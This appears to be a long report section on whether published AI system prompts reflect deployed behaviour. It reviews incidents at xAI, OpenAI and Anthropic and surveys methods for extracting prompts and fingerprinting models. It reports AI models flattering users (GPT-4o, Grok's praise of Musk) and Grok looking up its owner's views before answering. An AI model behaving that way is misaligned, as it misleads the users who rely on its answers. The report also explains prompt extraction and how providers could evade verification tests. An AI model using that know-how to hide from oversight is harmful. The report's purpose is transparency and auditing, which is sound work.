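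Ars Technica found in January that xAI had last changed the safety rules in the repository two months earlier. According to SourcePulse's listing from around the end of May, no file in the repository had changed for six months. If the listing is accurate, xAI changed nothing there in response to the scandal, even though X restricted image editing in January. xAI may have made all its corrections outside the prompt, or the repository may have been out of date by then.

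A separate problem in July 2026 did not involve a prompt. Users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the whole folder they ran it in to xAI's storage. One user reported that it had uploaded passwords, private keys and family photos. xAI switched the feature off and, within about a day, published the tool's entire source code, including its system prompts. Willison found remnants of the uploading code there. But xAI released the code without its earlier history, so readers could not inspect the version that had uploaded users' files.

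By October, a prompt written for Grok might no longer run on a Grok model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that, according to Musk, an assistant called Grok Bot would use whichever model was likely to give the best result. *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that an undated help article from the coding company Cursor describes this routing as already in place, and that the documentation is inconsistent about whether users can see which model answered. An instruction that xAI had tuned on its own model might affect Claude quite differently.

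### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. During the relevant stage of training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreeable answers. The company believed this and several other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial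 had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

On the Sunday night before the withdrawal, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick fix. Willison compared leaked copies from before and after, and found that OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one against sycophantic flattery. OpenAI attributes the flattery mostly to the weights. The old instruction may have contributed, but anyone who had only the two prompts would naturally conclude that it was the cause. A public page of dated prompts would have shown the edit on Sunday but nothing on Friday, when the behaviour changed.

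### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and described three overlapping bugs:

- The system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had configured for much longer inputs. This began on 5 August with 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
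- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A person who asked a question in English could find a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. When the software was choosing the next token, it could sometimes drop the most probable one from consideration.

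Even the full text of Anthropic's prompts from those weeks would not have revealed the bugs that caused the decline. Anthropic itself needed weeks to find them. Its tests missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Misdirected requests also tended to keep going to the same wrong servers, so some users could have problems all week while others noticed none.

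Deliberate cost-cutting could have produced much the same complaints. Anthropic's explanation is detailed and quite embarrassing for the company, which makes it more credible, but customers had to take it on trust. Suspicion returned in 2026, when developers complained that Anthropic had quietly made changes that degraded Claude Code, as Goldman mentions. The public page leaves out Claude Code's prompt, so developers couldn't use the page even to rule out the prompt as the cause.

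### Another model under the same name

Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers by accident, but OpenAI made switching between models part of the product when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI describes several models under that name: a main model, a smaller and faster one, "thinking" versions of both, and a more powerful thinking version called pro. In ChatGPT, a router decides how much reasoning a question needs. Soon after the launch, the router broke for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A fault like that can happen without any change to a prompt or a model's weights.

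The safety routing that OpenAI tested the following month was harder to notice. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that a switch became obvious only to someone who asked ChatGPT about it. A user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that some rerouted replies later carried the note "Used GPT-5". Users can learn from the note why the tone has suddenly changed, but not what instructions the substitute model received.

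In June 2026, Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5, then withdrew them within two days. This is the clearest case of a provider changing a model's behaviour in a way it meant users not to notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's reasons. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. With an invisible one, the company said, it could target the limits more narrowly, cause few false alarms and release the model sooner.

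*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that programs that probe a safeguard for ways round it try many versions of a request and keep the ones that avoid a refusal. If the model instead gives a somewhat worse answer, the program gets no clear signal about which version worked. Honest users get no clear signal either, so they can't report false alarms or tell whether the company has quietly extended the limits to other subjects. The essay also points out that Anthropic's launch announcement listed three kinds of restricted request but left out the one covered by the silent safeguard.

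Visible switching also makes it harder to describe how a model behaves. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of switching. The scoring method mattered much more on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 scored about 93%, but under 56% if the testers counted blocked questions as failures. Both numbers are correct, but a customer with biology questions will probably find the lower one more useful.

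### How well do models follow system prompts?

Researchers usually test whether a model obeys its system prompt by putting a rule in the prompt, giving the model a user request that contradicts that rule, and counting how often the model follows the rule.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 cases across nine tasks. In some cases all the instructions agreed, and in others a lower-priority instruction, such as one in the user's message or a tool's output, conflicted with the system prompt. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted. The best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

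In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues tested six models, including some of the leading ones of the time, on deliberately simple conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The system prompt might specify one language or format and the user another, so that a program could check which instruction the model had followed. The models did not consistently put the system prompt first. They also strongly preferred certain kinds of instruction, whether the system prompt or the user gave them. Claims to authority or expertise in an instruction's wording often influenced the models more than whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user message.

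Such tests are harsher than ordinary use, because most users are not trying to override instructions. Length is a more common difficulty, since a commercial prompt can contain hundreds of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking each to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required keywords. Many models followed nearly all the instructions when there were few, but the best model followed only 68% when there were 500. The models also tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

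Including a keyword is an artificial task, and only a few of the rules in a real prompt apply to any one answer. But small failure rates add up across rules. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time, 20 rules apply to an answer, and failures are independent, the model would follow all 20 about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Nearly one answer in five would break at least one rule.

These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, and training has since improved obedience. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions, generating new attacks during the training. Its average score across 16 tests of whether it prioritized the right instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Failures from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how today's best systems handle such conflicts. But a published prompt doesn't show whether the model had this kind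 of training, and a 2026 model could almost always follow an instruction that a 2024 model would have followed only loosely.

### Tendencies that an accurate prompt doesn't show

Grok 4 showed an unusually clear example of a trained-in tendency within days of its launch in July 2025. When people asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a case in which Grok was asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched only Musk's account and cited his position in its reasoning. It did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best kind of mango.

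xAI had given no such instruction in the prompt, where it asked for sources representing all sides. Willison's explanation was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and concluded that his opinions were a good guide to its own. xAI later gave a similar account. The wording of the question mattered too. When someone asked whom "one" should support, in place of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides.

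Something like this can happen with any model. If the weights make an answer very likely and the prompt doesn't mention the subject, the model will give that answer, and the prompt will still be accurate and complete.

The weights also determine how much a written rule can change a model's behavior. Suppose two models are asked the question about a child's dose of ibuprofen. Without any rule, the first gives a dose from memory 90% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time, so in practice they look much alike. The provider then adds the same rule against giving doses to both prompts, and the rule divides the odds of a dose by 100. For the first model, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.09 to 1, so it gives a dose in about 8% of its answers. For the second, they fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so it still gives a dose in about 91%. Real models are less regular, and the effect of a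 rule also depends on training, but the example shows how the same prompt can work well on one model and almost fail on another.

A published prompt can still give hints about the weights, because companies tend to write rules against things their models already do. OpenAI, for example, told a coding assistant not to mention goblins, presumably because it had been mentioning them. In July 2025 xAI wrote more directly in a comment in Grok's prompt that relying on public statements by Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was coming. Two days later it added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis. Anyone reading the repository could learn that the tendency existed, that it came from the model, and that the new instruction was a stopgap. This might be the most useful information in a published prompt,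 but readers get it only after the company has noticed the problem and decided to address it with a written instruction.

A tendency can also outlast the instruction, or come back in a different form. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Some users were probably trying to get absurd answers. But VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* reports that Grok was often far more critical when people asked the same questions about Bill Gates or others, which leading questions alone can't explain. Days earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had listed sycophancy among the tendencies the company measures, but a general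 test for flattery may well miss a bias toward one person. The cause is still unknown, and could be training, unpublished text or the posts Grok found when it searched.

### The incidents and the six claims

In the table, ✗ means the claim was false in the incident. If the company had published no prompt at the time, ✗ means the claim would have been false had the company published its approved version. A question mark means the evidence is unclear, and an empty cell means nothing in the incident counts against the claim. The table omits Grok Build's uploads because ordinary software made them, and none of the six claims covers ordinary software.

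The authenticity column is empty because no company in these cases turned out to have published a prompt it never used. That may be because companies don't do this, but outsiders would also find this kind of deception the hardest to detect.

| Incident | Authentic | Complete | Current | Same for all | Stated model and configuration | Predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | | | ✗ | | | ✗ |
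| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | | | | | ? (new weights, same name) | ✗ |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | | | ✗ | | | ✗ |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | | ✗ | ? | | | ✗ |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | | | | | | ✗ |
| Grok's personas, August 2025 | | ✗ | | ✗ | | ✗ |
| Anthropic's three bugs, August–September 2025 | | | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | | | | ? | ✗ | ? |
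| Grok's praise of Musk, November 2025 | | ? | | | | ✗ |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | | ? | ? | | | ✗ |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Grok Bot's use of Claude, October 2026 | | | | ? | ? | ? |

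## Can outsiders test which prompt and model are running?

In most of these incidents, outsiders noticed strange answers and had to rely on the company to explain them. They can also investigate for themselves, though only by sending messages and studying the replies. Researchers have developed such tests for both the prompt and the model.

### Asking a model for its instructions

Extraction means getting a model to repeat its hidden system prompt. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates above 80% against commercial systems. Anyone can then compare the extracted text with the published version.

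But the model generates this text as it does any other, one probable token at a time, so it may not copy accurately. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes an endpoint (an address where a provider offers a model) that was supposed to serve DeepSeek V4 Flash. While reasoning about its instructions, the model wrote "You are a large language model, trained by Google", but its replies named DeepSeek. Parikh treated the line as weak evidence because models make up instructions, and could not establish which model was answering.

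An extracted text may also be incomplete because the model stopped early, summarised a long passage, or left out something it was instructed to keep secret. Even a perfect copy shows only what one user received in one conversation, which may be why the two extractions of Claude Opus 5's prompt differ so much in length.

Extractions are more convincing when several people get the same text independently, using separate accounts and differently worded requests. If two invented prompts had a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing on any one arbitrary detail, such as the number of searches allowed, they would agree on ten such details about once in ten trillion attempts (20¹⁰).

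That calculation is too generous, because copies from the same model are not fully independent. When Parikh put one-word questions to 14 models weeks or months apart, their most common answers matched on 89% of the questions. A model could invent the same bland opening line every time, or repeat an old prompt that it saw in training. So agreement is the strongest evidence when the matching passages are long and unusual, or mention something more recent than the training data. Comparing copies also can't reveal a passage that every copy leaves out.

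### Hidden text on the bill

API customers have another clue, because they pay for each token the model processes. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers, and checked how many input tokens each bill listed. The count was 12 for GPT-4o and 1,247 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Every message Parikh sent to Grok had the same surplus of 1,235 tokens. From the second request on, the bill showed that 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache, which stores work already done on identical text. So somebody was putting the same passage, probably several hundred words long, in front of every question. Parikh could not see the passage or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. xAI publishes some text it adds to API requests, and anyone could count the tokens in that text to see whether it is long enough to explain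 the surplus.

A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text. GPT-5 and three later OpenAI models correctly stated the date, though the bill showed only 11 tokens for the question. The models had received the date without it appearing on the bill, so the billed token count is only a minimum for the amount of text a model received. People who use a chat app can't check token counts this way, since they don't get a bill for each message.

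### Testing for a known prompt

If a company has published its prompt, a tester doesn't need the model to reveal anything. The tester can run the same model with the published prompt and check whether the product's answers look similar. Levin and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, Prompt Detective, in 2025. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the procedure:

1. The tester puts the same questions, several times each, to the product and to a copy of the model that runs the known prompt.
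2. A program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The program averages the embeddings from each source and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, it mixes the answers from both sources, deals them into two random groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times to learn how much difference chance alone produces.
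5. If fewer than 5% of the random deals give averages at least as far apart as the real ones, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

If more than 5% do, the result is only "insufficient evidence". The test can therefore show that a prompt is false, but never that it is the real one. For example, someone who asks only about arithmetic may see no difference between two prompts with opposite rules about medicine.

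Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for changes over time. They compared answers before and after adding a religious or political slant to a short prompt, using five open-ended questions in each experiment. Across three models and both kinds of slant, they missed 10 of 417 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where nothing had changed. They also compared the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4 with a version they had rewritten to favour conservative Christian views. They detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 controls.

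The results are impressive, but all 37 Grok comparisons used the same pair of prompts, and the altered one had a strong slant. Kröger and Barkett also warn that the method can react to trivial edits, even a typo. Running it daily at the 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed, though a stricter threshold would reduce that number.

Chen and colleagues designed a looser test, for companies that suspect a rival of using a reworded copy of their prompt. For each question *k*, the tester computes

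δₖ = cos(μₖ, sₖ) − cos(μₖ, uₖ),

where cos is a measure of similarity, μₖ is the average embedding of answers under the known prompt, sₖ is the average for the suspected product, and uₖ is the average under an unrelated prompt on the same general subject. A positive score means that the product's answers are closer to the known prompt than the unrelated prompt's answers are. The tester asks 25 questions, three times each, and goes with the majority of the scores.

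The researchers tried this on four models with 288,000 answers. A random score from a reworded copy was higher than a random score from an unrelated prompt 87.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the copy ran on a different model, the figure fell to 72.5%. So a tester who doesn't know which model is running will find it harder to recognise the prompt.

Results depend heavily on which questions the tester asks. The prompt accounted for 43% of the variation in answers to school maths problems, which a model can work through in many styles, but under 2% on a broad multiple-choice exam. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate on new questions from 87.8% to 98.0% by selecting the exam questions on which two prompts produced the most different answers. A question about a child's ibuprofen dose would be a good choice for testing the published Opus 5 prompt, because the prompt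 has a rule about it, whereas a tester would learn nothing by asking for the capital of France.

The test is also easy to defeat. On one task with short answers, adding a single sentence asking for a formal tone cut the test's success rate from 97.8% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

A tester could check Claude's consumer app by sending the published prompt through Anthropic's API and comparing the answers with the app's. But the app also adds unpublished instructions that seem to be several times longer than the published ones, so a sensitive test would probably find a difference even if every published word were accurate. A less sensitive test might not flag the extra text, but it might also fail to flag one added sentence telling a shop's assistant to recommend the shop's own brand first.

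### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can test the model in much the same way. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to open-weight models serve the weights the developer released. They ran the original weights themselves, sent the same prompts to each company's endpoint, and measured how much the two sets of answers differed.

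Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer).

If the two sets of answers come from the same source, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.

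Suppose the tester asks each source ten times to name a colour. The reference model answers "blue" seven times and "red" three times, while the endpoint answers "blue" four times and "red" six times. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With these frequencies, two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

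To judge whether 0.18 is large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups of ten. About 37% of shuffles give a distance at least that large, so these answers are no evidence of a different model. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a distance that large.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia excerpt, and collected about ten answers per prompt. To evaluate the test, they altered five models in known ways, by rounding the weights or adding a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (its chance of detecting an alteration) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16.

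In a summer 2024 test of 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't show whether the cause was rounding, faulty sampling software or a different model.

### When a hidden prompt looks like another model

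An added system prompt can also make an honest provider fail such a test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system message of five small open-weight models, so any result indicating a different model was a false alarm. They tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, and another test, based on how the reference model ranks the answers, did so in 8. The single space alone triggered Gao and colleagues' test for three of the five models.

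A reader checking a company's disclosure would still want to know about an undisclosed prompt. But a test that flags a mismatch doesn't show whether the published prompt is incomplete or the stated model is wrong, and these are very different accusations.

Wang and colleagues propose identifying a model by the tools it chooses. For example, they might offer it three calendar tools that do the same job under different names, then ask it to schedule a meeting. Models develop stable preferences among such tools in training, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. The researchers repeated each of 20 such situations 50 times, for a total of 1,000 requests, which cost under a dollar at typical prices. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when they compared each of 36 models with itself. When they added system prompts, it raised one false alarm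 in 15 cases.

That is a big improvement, but the one false alarm came with the longest prompt, which had only about 50 tokens. Consumer apps use far longer prompts, so the error rate may not stay at one in 15 there.

### Identifying a model from single words

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that very short answers can also identify a model. Bruckner asked 165 models, in four languages, for such things as a random number, a colour or an animal. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

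Bruckner compared the frequencies of the answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The typical distance was 0.14 between two sets of answers from the same model, 0.23 for the same model at different providers, and 0.46 between different models. A tester who accepts a claimed identity when the distance is below some threshold will sometimes reject the genuine model and sometimes accept a different one. When the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests.

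Most providers are probably honest, so even a 7.3% error rate could produce more false accusations than correct ones. If 40 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 70 of the other 960. Nearly two thirds of the accusations would be false, so a flagged endpoint needs a second, different check. Bruckner sent the same system prompt to every model and didn't test what happens when a provider adds its own.

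Parikh used questions such as "Name a smell" to pick the most likely model from a list of 94. The method stores eight answers per question from every model and then scores each new answer by

(number of times the model gave this answer + 0.1) ÷ (8 + 0.1*V*),

where *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. Suppose *V* is 20, and one model said "petrichor" six times in eight while another never did. A new answer of "petrichor" scores 0.61 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, which makes the first 61 times as likely. The method multiplies these scores across all the questions. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

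Parikh also tested 14 of the models with a system prompt. The sentence "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking more questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 94% with the helpful-assistant prompt and 91% with the persona. These prompts were very short, as in the tool-choice experiment.

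Parikh then checked 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter and found that 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The remaining four show how much work it takes to explain a mismatch:

- An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma in two of three replies, and its token counts on three messages were exactly Gemma's. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release. Five days after OpenRouter had reproduced the token counts from its own records, it no longer listed the endpoint.
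- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. The likely explanation is that the provider had switched off the model's reasoning, because other providers' K2.5 gave similar answers with reasoning off.
- Parikh could not resolve the last two, the DeepSeek endpoint mentioned earlier and one run by Mistral itself.

Parikh's 92 matches in 96 and Gao and colleagues' 20 in 31 don't show that providers have become more honest. Parikh tested which of 94 models each endpoint most resembled, and a model with rounded weights still resembles the original. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed significantly, including 18 of the 92 matches. The method also always picks a model from its list, so it would match a model not on the list to the most similar one.

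*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an endpoint departs from a trusted reference, but does not identify the model. The researchers sent each of 12 fixed texts to each endpoint 50 times, asked for one token each time, and compared the frequencies with the probabilities reported by the developer's official service. For a DeepSeek model, the official service passed when tested against itself, but all six third-party services failed. The test can't show whether a provider changed the model, the precision or something else. The researchers did not test added system prompts separately, and any prompt that shifts the frequencies would count as a departure.

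| Test | Requests to the endpoint | Reported errors | With an added system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Misses a typical alteration 23% of the time; 5% false alarms by design | 10 false alarms in 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | None in 630 different pairs and 36 same-model pairs | 1 false alarm in 15 |
| Bruckner | About 120 to 600 | 10.6% to 7.3% of each kind | Not tested |
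| Parikh | 40 | Names the wrong model 7.5% of the time | Accuracy falls by 6 to 16 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 600, plus 20 long texts | Official service passed; too few controls for an error rate | Not tested |

### Switches that happen only sometimes

These error rates mostly assume that one model answers every request. If a provider sends a share *f* of requests to another model at random, the chance that *n* test requests reach it at least once is

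1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When *f* is 1%, 100 requests reach the other model with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 300 requests with probability 95%.

A tester could reach the other model without noticing, since only about three of those 300 answers would come from it and they might look ordinary. Parikh's method needs many answers from the same source. With five one-word answers, it identified the right model only 28% of the time. Tests that compare averages also need many more samples when the other model answers rarely. If 1% of the answers come from another model, the average moves by 1% of the full difference, and the squared distance that such tests use is one ten-thousandth of what it would be under complete replacement. The tester would need roughly 10,000 times as many samples to detect the change.

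Wang and colleagues measured this effect by mixing answers from large OpenAI models with answers from their cheaper "mini" versions. Their test detected GPT-4o-mini when the genuine GPT-4o answered 40% of requests, but not when GPT-4o answered half. For GPT-5.4, the test failed even when the genuine model answered only 40%. A provider could therefore replace half its answers with those of a cheaper model and pass.

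Wu and colleagues tried to catch occasional lapses by looking at the worst results as well as the average. They had each endpoint write 20 long texts and used the official model to measure how surprising each of 500 tokens was. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest single deviation, which an average would have hidden. But if 1% of texts came from another model, a set of 20 would include at least one of them only 18% of the time.

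The calculation also holds only if the provider switches at random. If the switch depends on a topic the tester never asks about, the chance of finding it is zero, regardless of the number of requests. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sending a random sample of ordinary requests would have needed about 10,000 for a 95% chance of triggering the limits at least once. A tester who asked only about children's medicine would never have triggered them, though one who asked about building frontier language models could have done so on the first attempt.

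A switch can also depend on the user. During Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, a user whose request was misdirected tended to keep reaching the same wrong servers, so a tester who sent 300 requests from one account could have learned little more than from a single request. Testers therefore need to spread their questions over many accounts, places and times of day.

A dishonest provider may also recognise the test and, as Wu and colleagues describe, send likely test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. If the questions are public, the provider can simply check for them against a list. Fresh questions make cheating harder. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations, it passed on those but failed on 12 new ones. But a provider may still recognise the type of question, since few ordinary customers ask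 a model to name a bird, a dessert and a reptile in a row. Questions that resemble a customer's normal work are harder to detect.

### Closed models have no independent reference

All these model tests need a trusted sample for comparison. With a closed-weight model, the only source is the company under investigation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services, including 50 that propose defences. Of the defences that check whether a provider serves and bills for what it promised, they found that customers can use only one, the test by Gao and colleagues, without the provider's help. They point out that this test needs reference weights to verify a model's identity. For a closed model, customers can only compare the service with their own earlier samples, which can reveal a change but can't show that the original was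 the promised model.

The newer methods don't remove this limit. They can help catch a reseller that swaps models, because the tester can use the developer's own service as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine matched OpenAI's official API. But if OpenAI were serving a different model from the one it describes, both samples would come from the substitute and would still match.

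Detecting change is still useful, especially if the company keeps a dated record of its prompts. Someone who had sampled Claude Opus 5 every day could check whether its answers shifted around the dates when Anthropic recorded new prompts. A clear shift on another day would be a good reason to ask Anthropic what changed. It wouldn't prove that the record was wrong, because Anthropic could have edited the unpublished instructions or changed the serving configuration. If a published prompt had been false from the first day, there would be no change to detect.

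Outsiders could test this much better if both the prompt and the weights were public. They could run the model with the published prompt and compare its answers with the product's, or even try to repeat the computation exactly. But the companies behind the best-known chat assistants tend to release only one of the two, or neither.

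## What do reproducible builds prove, and can they work for a language model?

Programmers already check software by repeating a computation exactly. Free software developers publish their source code, the text that people write and read, but most users install a program that a compiler has translated from that text into machine instructions. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, points out that nobody really knows whether the two correspond, not even the people who did the compiling. Similarly, readers of a published prompt can see a text but not what the company runs.

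A software build is reproducible if anyone starting from the same source gets an identical file. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes such builds, aims to let several independent parties agree on whether someone has tampered with a program during compilation.

### How people check a build

Suppose a developer releases a calendar program.

1. The developer publishes the source code and a list of the exact tools that went into the build, such as the version of the compiler.
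2. The developer removes anything that makes the output vary. Timestamps are by far the most common cause on Levsen's list, followed by the names of the folders in which the build took place.
3. Other people, known as rebuilders, install the same tools on their own machines and compile the source.
4. Each rebuilder hashes the result and compares it with the hash of the file that users download.

If an intruder on the developer's server adds code to the download, its hash won't match the rebuilders' hashes. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to make the same change on every rebuilder's machine, so the check gets stronger as more independent rebuilders take part. Levsen, who helps run the main rebuilding service for the free operating system Debian, knew of five or six such services and asked the audience whether they really wanted to trust only one person.

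Debian consists of tens of thousands of packages. On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, announced that Debian had started to block new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions.

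These figures come from rebuilding each package under the conditions Debian recorded when it made the original. Reproducible Builds also runs a stress test that deliberately varies those conditions, and 95.4% of the same release's packages for PC processors passed. Gevers argues that users should care about the first, easier test because it covers the files they install.

Most of the remaining mismatches are probably harmless, but a stray timestamp and a back door both change the hash, and someone has to investigate to tell them apart. Old software is also harder to rebuild. Reproducible Builds describes a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% could still be reproduced. Missing components caused most of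 the failures. Anyone investigating a year-old incident at an AI company would need the old tools as well as the old source.

### A compromised compiler

A matching hash shows that the program came from the published source and tools, but not that either is any good. If the source contains a security hole, every rebuilt copy will contain it too.

A compromised tool is harder to spot than bad source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of Unix, described altering a compiler so that it added a back door (a secret password) whenever it compiled Unix's login program. The altered compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would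 still add the back door to the login program.

research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) demonstrates the attack with Thompson's original code, which is only 99 lines long plus a 20-line script. After a rebuild of both the compiler and the login program from clean source, the secret password still gave full control of the machine. If all of Debian's rebuilders used a compiler like this, they would all produce the same compromised program, and their hashes would match.

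*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to test a suspect compiler, *A*, using its source code, *s*, and a second, unrelated compiler, *T*. The tester first compiles *s* with *T*. The result, *B*, should do the same job as *A*, although its machine code will differ because another compiler produced it. The tester then compiles *s* again, this time with *B*. If *A* has no hidden back door and its builds are reproducible, the output should be identical to *A*, bit for bit. *T* can be very slow, and it can even contain a back door, as long as the back door doesn't affect this result.

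A dishonest AI provider wouldn't need anything as elaborate as Thompson's attack. It could let a hundred rebuilders confirm its build and still run a different program on its servers. Debian's users can hash the program on their own computers, but people using a chat assistant receive only answers. They can learn the right program's hash from a reproducible build, but they can't check whether the server has loaded that program. The hash of a published prompt has the same limitation.

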